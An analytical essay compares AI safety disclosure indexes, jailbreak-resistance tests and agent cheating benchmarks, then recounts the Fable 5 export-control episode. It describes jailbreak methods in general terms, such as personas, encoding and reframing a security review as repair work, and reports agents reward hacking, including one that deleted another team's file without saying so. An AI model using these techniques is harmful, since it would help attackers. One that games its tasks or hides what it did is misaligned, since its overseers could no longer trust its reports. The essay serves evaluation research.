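The joint last place was in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of an index that began at Stanford. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no items worth one point each. There are 34 items on what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use and the company's oversight of it. Only 14 items cover capabilities, risks and the measures built into the model to reduce those risks, the topics that take up most of a typical system card. The item on how much water the final training run used counts as much as the item on whether the developer tested the model's risks before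 release.

A company can therefore publish hundreds of pages of safety tests and still get a modest score. The average was 41 points. IBM came first with 95, followed by Writer and AI21 Labs. All three sell mainly to businesses. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle, and xAI and the image company Midjourney got 14 points each.

xAI's failing grade came from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose latest edition appeared in July. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, from risk assessment to governance. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave letter grades for the domains they knew best, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain and then averaged the domains. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek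 and Mistral failed.

Many of the indicators have little to do with disclosure. Some concern a model's scores on safety benchmarks or a company's military work, and one records whether the company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company that opposes such a ban can lose credit on that indicator even if it reports its tests openly. The ranking also varies by domain. In risk assessment, the domain closest to the content of system cards, the top three companies all got a C+, and the institute put OpenAI slightly ahead. The experts' individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't see how much they disagreed. The experts used evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, six days before Anthropic published the Fable 5 card.

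xAI did much better in the AI Transparency Atlas of Mamirov and colleagues. Their scheme gives safety evaluations 25 per cent of the total, critical risks such as cyberattacks 20 per cent and training data 15 per cent. The scoring is automatic. A program searches the web for information on each item, and three language models vote on whether the documentation is detailed, superficial or absent. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80 per cent, while most providers fell below 60.

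| | Wan and colleagues | Future of Life Institute | Mamirov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 13 companies | Nine companies | 50 models |
| Credit | Yes or no, from two researchers | Letter grades from a panel of experts | Detailed, mentioned or absent, by vote of three AI models |
| Weights | Equal for all items | Up to each expert | Fixed, with 45 per cent for safety evaluations and critical risks |
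| xAI's result | 14 out of 100 | F | About 80 per cent |

Much of the gap is probably because xAI's documents concentrate on refusals, resistance to attack and dual-use risk, which carry a lot of weight in the Atlas and hardly any in the Stanford index. The indexes also covered xAI at different times, and the Stanford index scored an older model, Grok 3.

The weights also affect which omissions look most serious. In the Atlas, the 50 models together lost 148 points for missing information on deception, 124 on hallucinations and 116 on child safety. Each of these items is worth 4 points, so the models could lose up to 200 points on each. Red-teaming results are worth only 1 point, so even if no developer had published any, the models would have lost 50 points, too few to put the item near the top of the list.

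### Why scores rise and fall

The average score in the Stanford index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but this doesn't necessarily mean that companies disclosed less, because the index itself changed. Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the 100 items unchanged, and 55 were new. They also made several items stricter. In 2024, a company earned a point for almost any description of what its model could do, whereas in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for.

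The mix of companies also changed. The four companies new to the index scored 14, 14, 26 and 32, while the other nine averaged about 49. But some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, and it was still one of the top three.

A score also depends on how much effort the company puts into the index. Companies can write their own report for the scorers, but only 30 per cent of those contacted agreed to, down from 74 per cent a year earlier, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Anthropic was among those that submitted no report, so the researchers searched for its disclosures themselves. All 13 companies could respond to their draft scores. On average, they clarified or added information on 19 items, and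 their scores rose by almost 10 points.

A disclosure score, like a capability score, also depends partly on how hard someone looked. For the six companies without a report of their own, Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search for information in addition to the human researchers. On average, the agent found more than the researchers on 13 items per company and less on 8.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face. All but two had a model card, and about three quarters had some safety-specific content. Although more people depend on popular models, the number of downloads explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how much the cards covered safety and governance. Who had made the model mattered more. Meta's and Google's cards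 tended to contain many safety terms, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few.

This suggests that users put little pressure on developers to document their models well. But Chae and colleagues measured depth by counting keywords, so a card gets credit for merely warning that the model "may generate harmful content." We can see from their results that developers have consistent habits, but we can't judge whose reports are more useful.

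Mamirov and colleagues graded the content of 100 Hugging Face model cards. Over 90 per cent covered the model's architecture, computing needs and evaluation metrics. About 65 per cent covered safety evaluations and 60 per cent covered bias. Only interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, was clearly below half, at about 20 per cent. Most of the figures are therefore higher than they should be if, as the paper states, safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half of the cards. The more common weakness was that cards mentioned safety tests without describing them in any detail.

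### Putting scattered results in one place

Some projects collect what developers have published so that readers can compare it themselves. Free Systems' trading cards let visitors compare models and look for gaps in their safety evidence. The set is better for following one company over time than for comparing companies, because 16 of the 28 cards cover OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and only two cover Google's.

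Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a much larger system, which gathers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks from leaderboards, papers and developers' reports. Because different tests can share a name, the system traces each score to the exact benchmark, the part of the benchmark and the scoring rule. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced section of a version called MATH-500.

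The system then checks whether the report gives the settings needed to repeat the test, how complete the benchmark's documentation is, who reported the result, and whether reports of the same measurement agree. If two scores differ by more than 5 per cent, it flags them and lists any differences in the set-up, such as the number of worked examples the testers gave the model.

Only one party had reported a score for 98.2 per cent of the combinations of model and benchmark, so most results have no second score to be checked against. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5 per cent in 94 of 181 cases. Developers also documented their tests less fully than outsiders did. For 180 combinations that both had reported, outsiders gave about 17 per cent of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and developers gave none.

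The flags have two weaknesses. The 5 per cent limit is the same for every test and ignores chance, so a difference of three questions on a 40-question test is enough to trigger a flag. A result may also have no flag because there is no other result of its kind, so a missing flag doesn't show that a result is comparable with others.

Reuel and colleagues also warn that the completeness score measures "adequacy not rigor". As with the STREAM checklist, a bad test can get full marks if it is described well. They publish no grades or rankings, partly because they want to make gaps visible rather than enforce a standard.

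### The danger of filling every cell

Some of the numbers needed to rank developers in a single table don't exist. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) compiled public evidence on ten models and seven indicators: capability, resistance to a single jailbreak attempt, resistance to 100 attempts, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), privacy, transparency and how easily outsiders can audit the model. It put all the results on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better. But the results came from different tests, and 13 of the 70 scores were estimates.

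The scores may involve more guesswork than this. A second table, on the sources of the scores, lists 27 of the 70 as estimated and another five as a mix of reported and estimated values. Ulurmak and Kurban treat the two classifications as distinct, but a reader who sees only the scores would not know how many are indirect.

The column for 100 jailbreak attempts is the most worrying case. Meta's Llama 4 has the best score, 0.52, well ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 with 0.37. According to the table of sources, only Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 had a directly reported value, and the other eight were estimated. The two scores look equally reliable because they appear in the same column with two decimal places, but Llama 4's is an estimate and Opus 4.5's is a measurement, so we can't conclude that Llama 4 is harder to jailbreak.

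Combining the columns adds another problem, because the panel's overall safety score mixes disclosure with behaviour. It averages the six indicators other than capability, and two of those, transparency and ease of auditing, measure disclosure. On the four that concern the model's behaviour, Google's Gemini 3 leads Mistral Large 3 by 0.04. Including the two disclosure indicators increases the lead to 0.14, so most of Gemini 3's apparent advantage in safety comes from disclosure.

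Ulurmak and Kurban present the panel as an illustration, not a ranking. They recommend reporting capability, behaviour and disclosure separately, which would prevent this confusion.

### More disclosure does not mean more safety

A high disclosure score means that a company has told the public more, not that its models are safer, because most indexes give the same credit for publishing a bad result as a good one. They also rarely check whether the published information is true. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

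Suppose developers E and F each run 40 safety tests on their models, and each model fails four. E publishes all 40 results, while F publishes 20, all passes. E scores 100 per cent on a disclosure index and F scores 50 per cent. A journalist who counts reported failures finds four for E and none for F. The index makes E look safer and the failure count makes F look safer, but the models did equally well.

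For its winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute recorded what eight developers had disclosed about tests for dangerous capabilities. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, the cybersecurity entry was "Not Mentioned". Someone who searched the documents for warning signs would have found one at Google and none at the other three companies, but would have learned nothing about whether those three companies' models could help with cyberattacks.

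If customers and officials react only to bad news, developers will learn to publish less of it. Disclosure indexes can counteract this by crediting openness whatever the results. They work best when nobody mistakes them for safety rankings, since a company that gets a reputation for safety just by publishing a lot has less reason to fix the problems it reports.

### When silence is evidence

One could reply that a developer's silence is informative. Companies with reassuring results have good reason to publish them, so a company that publishes nothing probably had a bad result. In the full version of this argument, which economists call unravelling, the developer with the best result publishes it to stand out from the rest. That lowers the average among those still silent, so the next-best developer has a reason to publish, and so on until only the worst has anything to gain from silence.

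How much we can infer depends on how often developers with good results publish them. Suppose 100 developers run a test, 50 of them find a serious problem, and 10 of those 50 publish the result.

| Share of developers without a problem who publish | Silent developers without a problem | Chance that a silent developer found a problem |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 5 | 40 / 45 ≈ 89 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 35 | 40 / 75 ≈ 53 per cent |

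Silence is strong evidence of a problem in the first case, but we learn almost nothing from it in the second, because we would have put the chance of a problem at 50 per cent anyway. Developers with good results may well keep quiet when publication would reveal dangerous information or trade secrets. For instance, companies rarely describe how they protect their models' weights from theft, and the Future of Life Institute doesn't try to grade them on it. We can't use silence to tell careful companies from careless ones when almost all of them are silent.

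The argument also assumes that the developer ran the test. In the winter 2025 evidence, five of the eight developers, including Meta and xAI, mentioned no tests of whether their models could automate AI research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published such tests, so there was no general obstacle to publishing them. The five may not have run any, or they may have withheld the results. Either would be a reason to doubt their diligence, but not to think their models were better at AI research than OpenAI's. A company with a weaker model may have seen no need for the test.

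An omission from one document can also be misleading. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro did not explain how the company had tested the model's capacity for deception, but Google's researchers had described the methods in a separate paper. Companies in different countries also face different rules about what to publish, so the institute gives its experts a summary of Chinese regulation to keep them from judging Chinese companies by American and European habits.

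A developer's silence about a test result is most informative when the test is standard in the industry, publishing the result would be easy and safe, and we have good reason to think the developer ran the test. The case is stronger if the developer used to publish the result and stopped without giving a reason. Even then, we can infer only that something is probably wrong, not how serious it is.

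## Outside tests that treat every developer's model alike

Anyone who can pay for access to several companies' models can test them without waiting for the developers to publish results. An outside tester can give every model the same requests, use the same attacks and budget, and have the same grader judge the answers. A gap between two scores then can't come from one company picking easier questions or counting fewer answers as harmful.

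Test conditions can still differ between models. Testers have to choose settings for each model, such as how long it reasons before answering, and the companies don't all offer the same options. When a request fails, an outsider often can't tell whether the model refused, a classifier blocked the answer or an older model replied instead. Developers also change their safeguards after a test. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its refusal test changed from one day to the next, so a ranking can go out of date quickly.

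The choice of attacks can also affect how developers rank. Suppose company A filters the text of each request, while company B monitors what its model computes as it answers. Requests written in a cipher may get past A's filter but not B's monitor. A tester who relies on such attacks will rank B higher, although other attacks might have favoured A.

### Two rivals test each other

In an early attempt in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published their findings that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered far more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well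 overall as the Claude models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse.

The two companies each used their own procedure. Each had also developed its tests while working on its own models, so it was probably best at finding the kinds of fault it already knew.

Anthropic has since tested rivals' models by itself. In summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) put at least 14 models from six developers through the same simulations to find cases where a model working as an agent acts against the interests of the people it works for. But Anthropic wrote the scenarios and built six of the models. Testers who don't compete with the companies they rank avoid that particular conflict of interest.

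### The price of a reliable break

FAR.AI, a non-profit, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to break each model's safeguards (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The researchers divided known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, such as giving the model a persona, encoding the request or asking the model to fill the gaps in an invented manual. They combined the blocks at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together 500 more. The harmful requests covered five areas, with 72 requests in each: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

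Trying every attack on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI tested in three stages. An attack had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests in an area, then on at least 12 of 24 new ones, and finally on at least 54 of the full 72. FAR.AI called an attack a universal jailbreak if it passed all three stages in at least one area. An attack that works three times out of four has about a 97 per cent chance of passing the first stage, so this shortcut probably missed few attacks that would have passed the final one.

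| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Expertise made a large difference. About 6 per cent of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77 per cent of the red-teamer's. The red-teamer's attacks were also general-purpose rather than adapted to any one model.

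One setting, the reasoning level, differed between the models, but the difference strengthens the result. FAR.AI ran Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at their highest level, which usually makes a model harder to jailbreak. It ran Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium level in the first stage, and they still resisted jailbreaking.

The dollar figures need more care. FAR.AI's detailed estimate is roughly

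cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per attack × attacks tried before one works

The price per attempt depends on what the developer charges. If the developer halved its prices and changed nothing else, its model would appear half as expensive to break.

How the price is calculated matters even more. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI put the price of breaking Grok 4.5 in its weakest area, cybersecurity, at $24. This seems to be the simple average, FAR.AI's spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The technical report also gives prices for two hypothetical attackers and adjusts for nearly identical jailbreaks.

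| How the price is calculated | Grok 4.5, cybersecurity |
|---|---|
| Simple average | $24 |
| Attacker who screens attacks before testing them fully | $206 |
| Attacker who tests every attack fully | $954 |

By the second method, of the four areas in which FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5, cybersecurity cost the most to break and chemical weapons the least, at $102. The order of the four models is much more stable. When Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions behind their estimate, Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

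The $14,000 figure for the two strongest models mostly reflects the size of the test. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true success rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 0.3 per cent, by the same reasoning as for the 2,000 failed submissions on Fable 5. An attacker would then need more than 333 attempts on average to succeed, and FAR.AI calculated what those would cost. If it had tried 2,000 attacks without success, the figure would have roughly doubled with no change in the models. The figure is also the same for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so we can't use it to tell which is better defended.

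The automatic grader was another source of error. FAR.AI compared its verdicts with human judgments of 600 answers and found that the grader wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of the harmless answers but missed 23.6 per cent of the real jailbreaks. If the misses were evenly spread, an attack that worked on all 72 requests would get credit for about 55, one more than it needed.

In biology, the grader missed a third of the real jailbreaks, so by the same reasoning a perfect attack would get credit for only 48 requests and fail. This may partly explain why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. But the misses can't have been spread quite as evenly as this assumes, because FAR.AI found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3.

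FAR.AI argues that these errors don't affect the comparison between models, since the grader missed similar shares of jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. FAR.AI had less evidence for the stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. After a second review, none of the 200 sampled answers from these two models counted as a jailbreak, so the sample couldn't show how often the grader misses their jailbreaks.

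### Why GPT-5.6 held here and broke elsewhere

UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of its pre-launch tests, often within hours. FAR.AI tested the model in the week of 13 July, a few days after launch, and found none. OpenAI had by then worked on fixing the jailbreaks that UK AISI reported, but the results probably differ mainly because the two testers used different kinds of attack.

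FAR.AI used only static attacks, which follow a fixed script whatever the model replies. Timm and colleagues explain that attacks that adapt to the model's answers can be especially effective against the best-defended models, but that running them on so many requests would have been too expensive. UK AISI's testers could adapt their attacks and see how OpenAI's classifiers labelled each message.

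Feedback can greatly reduce the number of attempts an attacker needs. Suppose an attack works only if the attacker gets ten yes-or-no choices right, such as whether to use a persona. An attacker who tries random combinations will need 1,024 attempts on average, while one who can tell after each attempt whether the last change helped will need about ten. Real classifiers give less clear feedback than this, but a tester who sees their labels is closer to the second attacker than the first.

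The two testers also set different tasks. FAR.AI sent requests through the API and graded the model's text replies. The model had no tools and received at most a few scripted follow-up messages. UK AISI also tested the model on long cyber tasks in which it used tools.

The two results are compatible because cheap attacks assembled from public techniques failed against GPT-5.6 Sol, while skilled testers with privileged access succeeded against GPT-5.6. FAR.AI's result is more relevant to a regulator worried about amateurs, and UK AISI's is more relevant to one worried about well-funded groups, although such groups would not normally have the same access.

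### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker covers both resistance to misuse and the behaviour of agents, with 17 benchmarks and results for 78 models. For 54 models, it gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. For chemical weapons, the chance is 1.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the chances are 2.9 and 6.2 per cent.

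Gray Swan gets many of its attacks from public competitions in which participants don't know which model they are attacking. This keeps them from going easy on a favourite company or concentrating on one they dislike. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan relaunched the competitions in October with $300,000 in prize money. Participants' skill varies widely. In Gray Swan's figures for 26 models, 2.8 per cent of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, and about three quarters of the 4,508 participants never broke a model.

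The tracker's best-known result concerns reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score or appears to finish a task without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report doing so. Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 such scenarios and repeated each variant five times.

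GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8 per cent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports cheating rates of 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 and 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7.

Gray Swan averages each model's cheating rates over the 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4 per cent. Fable 5.2 could therefore have done worse than GPT-6.2 Astra solely because of one scenario. Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 scenarios to reach 62.8 per cent. Its rate is a poor guide to Google's other models, since Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0 per cent of runs.

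OpenAI's models had done worse than Anthropic's in earlier tests. The Decoder reported how often five models broke the rules when UK AISI gave them hacking exercises. The table shows some of those rates beside Gray Swan's.

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, hacking exercises | Claude Mythos Preview 7.8%; Opus 4.7 9.1% | GPT-5.5 11.4%; GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6% |
| Gray Swan, ordinary tasks | Fable 5.2 4.1%; Opus 5.5 4.1% | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%; GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1% |

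The fifth model, GPT-5.4, cheated in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1 per cent. If the other models had about as many runs and we treat all runs as independent, the 6.3-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview has a margin of error of plus or minus 3.9 points. The 2.3-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 could easily be due to chance.

METR's test results are consistent with UK AISI's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from four developers and found the lowest rate of reward hacking, zero, in a Claude model.

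OpenAI may well have reduced cheating between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2, but the tasks also changed. A hacking exercise rewards finding ways around obstacles, so it may make a model more likely to break rules than tidying a file store does. Someone would have to run GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same tasks to separate the two explanations.

### Balancing refusals against usefulness

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index on 1 December 2026. *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a score that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers, with more weight on the refusals. As with the disclosure indexes, the choice of weights can change which of two models scores higher. Artificial Analysis adapted four of the five tests from public ones and developed the fifth, which checks whether a model still refuses harmful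 requests when someone uses common jailbreak techniques.

The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons of mass destruction. It leaves out bias and political preference, where people disagree about the right answer. This makes the grading less controversial, but a business can learn little from a good score about how a model handles the borderline requests its staff are more likely to make.

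Artificial Analysis also had to decide what equal treatment means for open-weight models, which anyone can download. It tests closed models through their developers' services, with any filters they include, but runs open-weight models on its own computers without safety classifiers. An open-weight model may therefore score worse than a commercial service that runs the same model behind a filter. I think this is the right choice for measuring misuse, because an attacker can download the model and leave out the filter. But someone choosing a chatbot for a school would want to know how the filtered service performs.

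### Covert tests by a government auditor

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested chatbots without telling the companies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, dated 16 October 2026 and released to the public on 18 November, covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most widely used platforms in April. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO consulted experts, then chose two scenarios, a bomb attack meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid, and randomly assigned two platforms to each.

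All four platforms produced attack plans that GAO considered feasible, each in under 12 hours. The plans included specific targets, times and methods. Company officials generally responded that they would keep improving safety.

Unlike the usual arrangements, covert testing prevents a company from giving testers a specially prepared version of its model or watching their accounts more closely than anyone else's. GAO also has no reason to please a developer, because Congress funds it.

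But GAO's design isn't suited to ranking the platforms. GAO labels them A to D and tested each on only one scenario. Even if GAO revealed the names, we couldn't tell whether a platform that produced a bomb plan was better or worse defended than one that produced a plan for attacking the grid. GAO also needed only one plan from each platform, whereas FAR.AI counted an attack only if it worked on three quarters of the requests in an area.

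That difference helps explain why Claude and ChatGPT failed GAO's test in the spring while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up in FAR.AI's test in July. The July models were also newer. Researchers at the technology company Cisco had results similar to GAO's. The Next Web reports that they obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation, with success rates of up to 88 per cent. FAR.AI's fixed scripts couldn't adjust to a conversation that way.

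### Where the rankings agree

The rankings agree most about which safeguards are weakest. The security company F5 (2026) reported in August that Fable 5 had entered its commercial leaderboard at the top for security and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. Fable 5's safeguards also held in FAR.AI's test, and Grok 4.5's were the cheapest to break. Gray Swan's rates for chemical and biological misuse put OpenAI ahead of Google, as FAR.AI's did, although Gray Swan tested newer models from both companies.

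When testers with different methods and customers rank the models in the same order, a quirk of one test is unlikely to be the reason. The testers could still all miss the same weaknesses, since people who build such tests often draw on public jailbreak techniques.

The rankings agree much less when the testers measure different things. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two strongest models in FAR.AI's jailbreak test but had the worst record for cheating in METR's test. These results are compatible because refusing to help an attacker and completing tasks without cheating require different training. The cheating results matter more to a customer who wants an agent to maintain software, while the jailbreak results matter more to one who runs a public chatbot.

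### What testers should disclose about themselves

Outside testers also have interests that readers need to know about. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard format for testers to explain who they are and how they worked. It also scored 20 evaluation reports, written by developers and outside testers from 2023 to 2025, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive).

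| What testers should disclose | Average score |
|---|---|
| What they tested and for what purpose | 1.25 |
| How they tested it and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Who reviewed the work and how to report errors | 1.10 |
| Their expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Their access, time, computing power and money | 0.35 |
| How they were chosen and who paid them | 0.15 |

Of the 20 reports, 17 contained nothing on the last item and 13 contained nothing on access and resources. Readers need this information to judge whether a tester was independent or whether a failed attack was a serious attempt. As with the STREAM checklist, the scores reflect how thorough the reporting was, not how good the tests were.

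FAR.AI's technical report would do well on access because it gives the dates, the reasoning levels and the grader's mistakes. FAR.AI's ties to developers appear in a separate announcement, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, which describes its red teaming of GPT-5 and more than $30 million in new funding. OpenAI made fixes after that red teaming, so it may have been better prepared than xAI for the kind of attack FAR.AI used a year later. That would be a real improvement in safety, but also an advantage in the test.

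Gray Swan's ties are more direct because it sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* promises them findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card." Anthropic, whose models did well in the cheating test, had hired Gray Swan for its jailbreaking competition in June. This doesn't mean Gray Swan favoured a customer. Companies that pay for outside tests may care more about safety, and Gray Swan publishes an independence policy. But a start-up that depends on a few large customers has little to gain from embarrassing them, so it helps that UK AISI and METR also measure cheating.

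Artificial Analysis worked with Nvidia and Microsoft to develop the list of risks behind its index, and Gray Swan and other companies supported the work. Its partners also identified the harms of greatest concern. Some of these partners build models themselves, so they may have an interest in what the index covers. The list of partners is public, so readers can take this into account.

### Access and preparation for the test

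Developers decide who can test a model before launch and how much help the testers get. If they judge testers by how lenient their last report was, the most critical testers will gradually lose access. Differences in access also make companies harder to compare, even when they all act in good faith. OpenAI gave UK AISI unusually close access, which probably helped the institute find jailbreaks faster. A company that gave its testers only a public login would probably have received a more favorable report.

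Testers can avoid this by using the same public access for every model, as FAR.AI did, but they will miss weaknesses that take inside knowledge to find. It would be better to run tests both with and without inside knowledge and report them separately. The public-access tests would allow a fair comparison between companies, and the others would be a harder test of each company's safeguards.

Developers can also prepare for a test they have seen before. FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted version of its report before publication so that they could fix the weaknesses. That was responsible, but if FAR.AI used the same attacks again, the improvement would look larger than it was. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private, but this protection is incomplete for closed models, because testers normally have to send their questions to the developer's servers.

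FAR.AI held some attacks back, which makes it possible to test whether a model blocks unfamiliar attacks as well as those its developer has seen. If a new model blocks 99 per cent of the attacks its developer has seen and 70 per cent of equally difficult ones it hasn't, the second figure is the better estimate of how well the model will block new attacks.

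## The Fable 5 export controls and the comparison with GPT-5.6

In June 2026, US officials had about a day to decide how serious a reported jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5 was. They had no standard way to compare it with what other companies' models could do, and their order took Fable 5, Anthropic's best public model, offline for almost three weeks. A month later, OpenAI disclosed jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and no such order followed.

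### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave the less restricted Mythos 5 only to a few partners for defensive security work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that the government had not objected.

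That week, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, tested Fable 5's safeguards. The model refused to review some code for security problems, but it identified the flaws when the researchers reworded the request as ordinary repair work. In one case it also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about its report. According to Axios, at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

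On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

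Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* names the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis for the directive. The act lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for exports that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such notices about chip sales to China, but never one that applied to every foreigner. The government had published neither the order nor its reasons when Just Security examined the case.

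Anthropic and the administration then held daily talks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations, which Poireault (2026) describes in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Anthropic meanwhile trained its new classifier to block Amazon's technique.

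The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

### What officials feared

Only safeguards separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5, so a jailbreak that removed them would in effect give every user the restricted model. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Defense One (2026) reports that, according to Senator Mark Warner, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) said Mythos broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. The remark is second-hand, but it helps explain the alarm.

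David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the administration's account on X. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* (2026), Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had bypassed the safeguards separating the two models. He said that officials asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and that Amodei refused. The administration then issued the order "reluctantly", Sacks said.

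Anthropic's source told Axios that the government had cited a threat without giving details. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order and considered the finding minor. Officials who thought the finding was urgent could easily have taken that judgment as a refusal.

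Officials and Anthropic also disagreed about who had the burden of proof. Officials wanted Fable 5 offline until Anthropic had fixed the problem, while Anthropic wanted it online until someone showed that the problem was dangerous. A pause of a day or two for testing would have been easy to defend because the model behind the safeguards was so powerful. Keeping the model offline for almost three weeks is harder to justify if the tests showed that the finding was minor.

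### What weaker models could do

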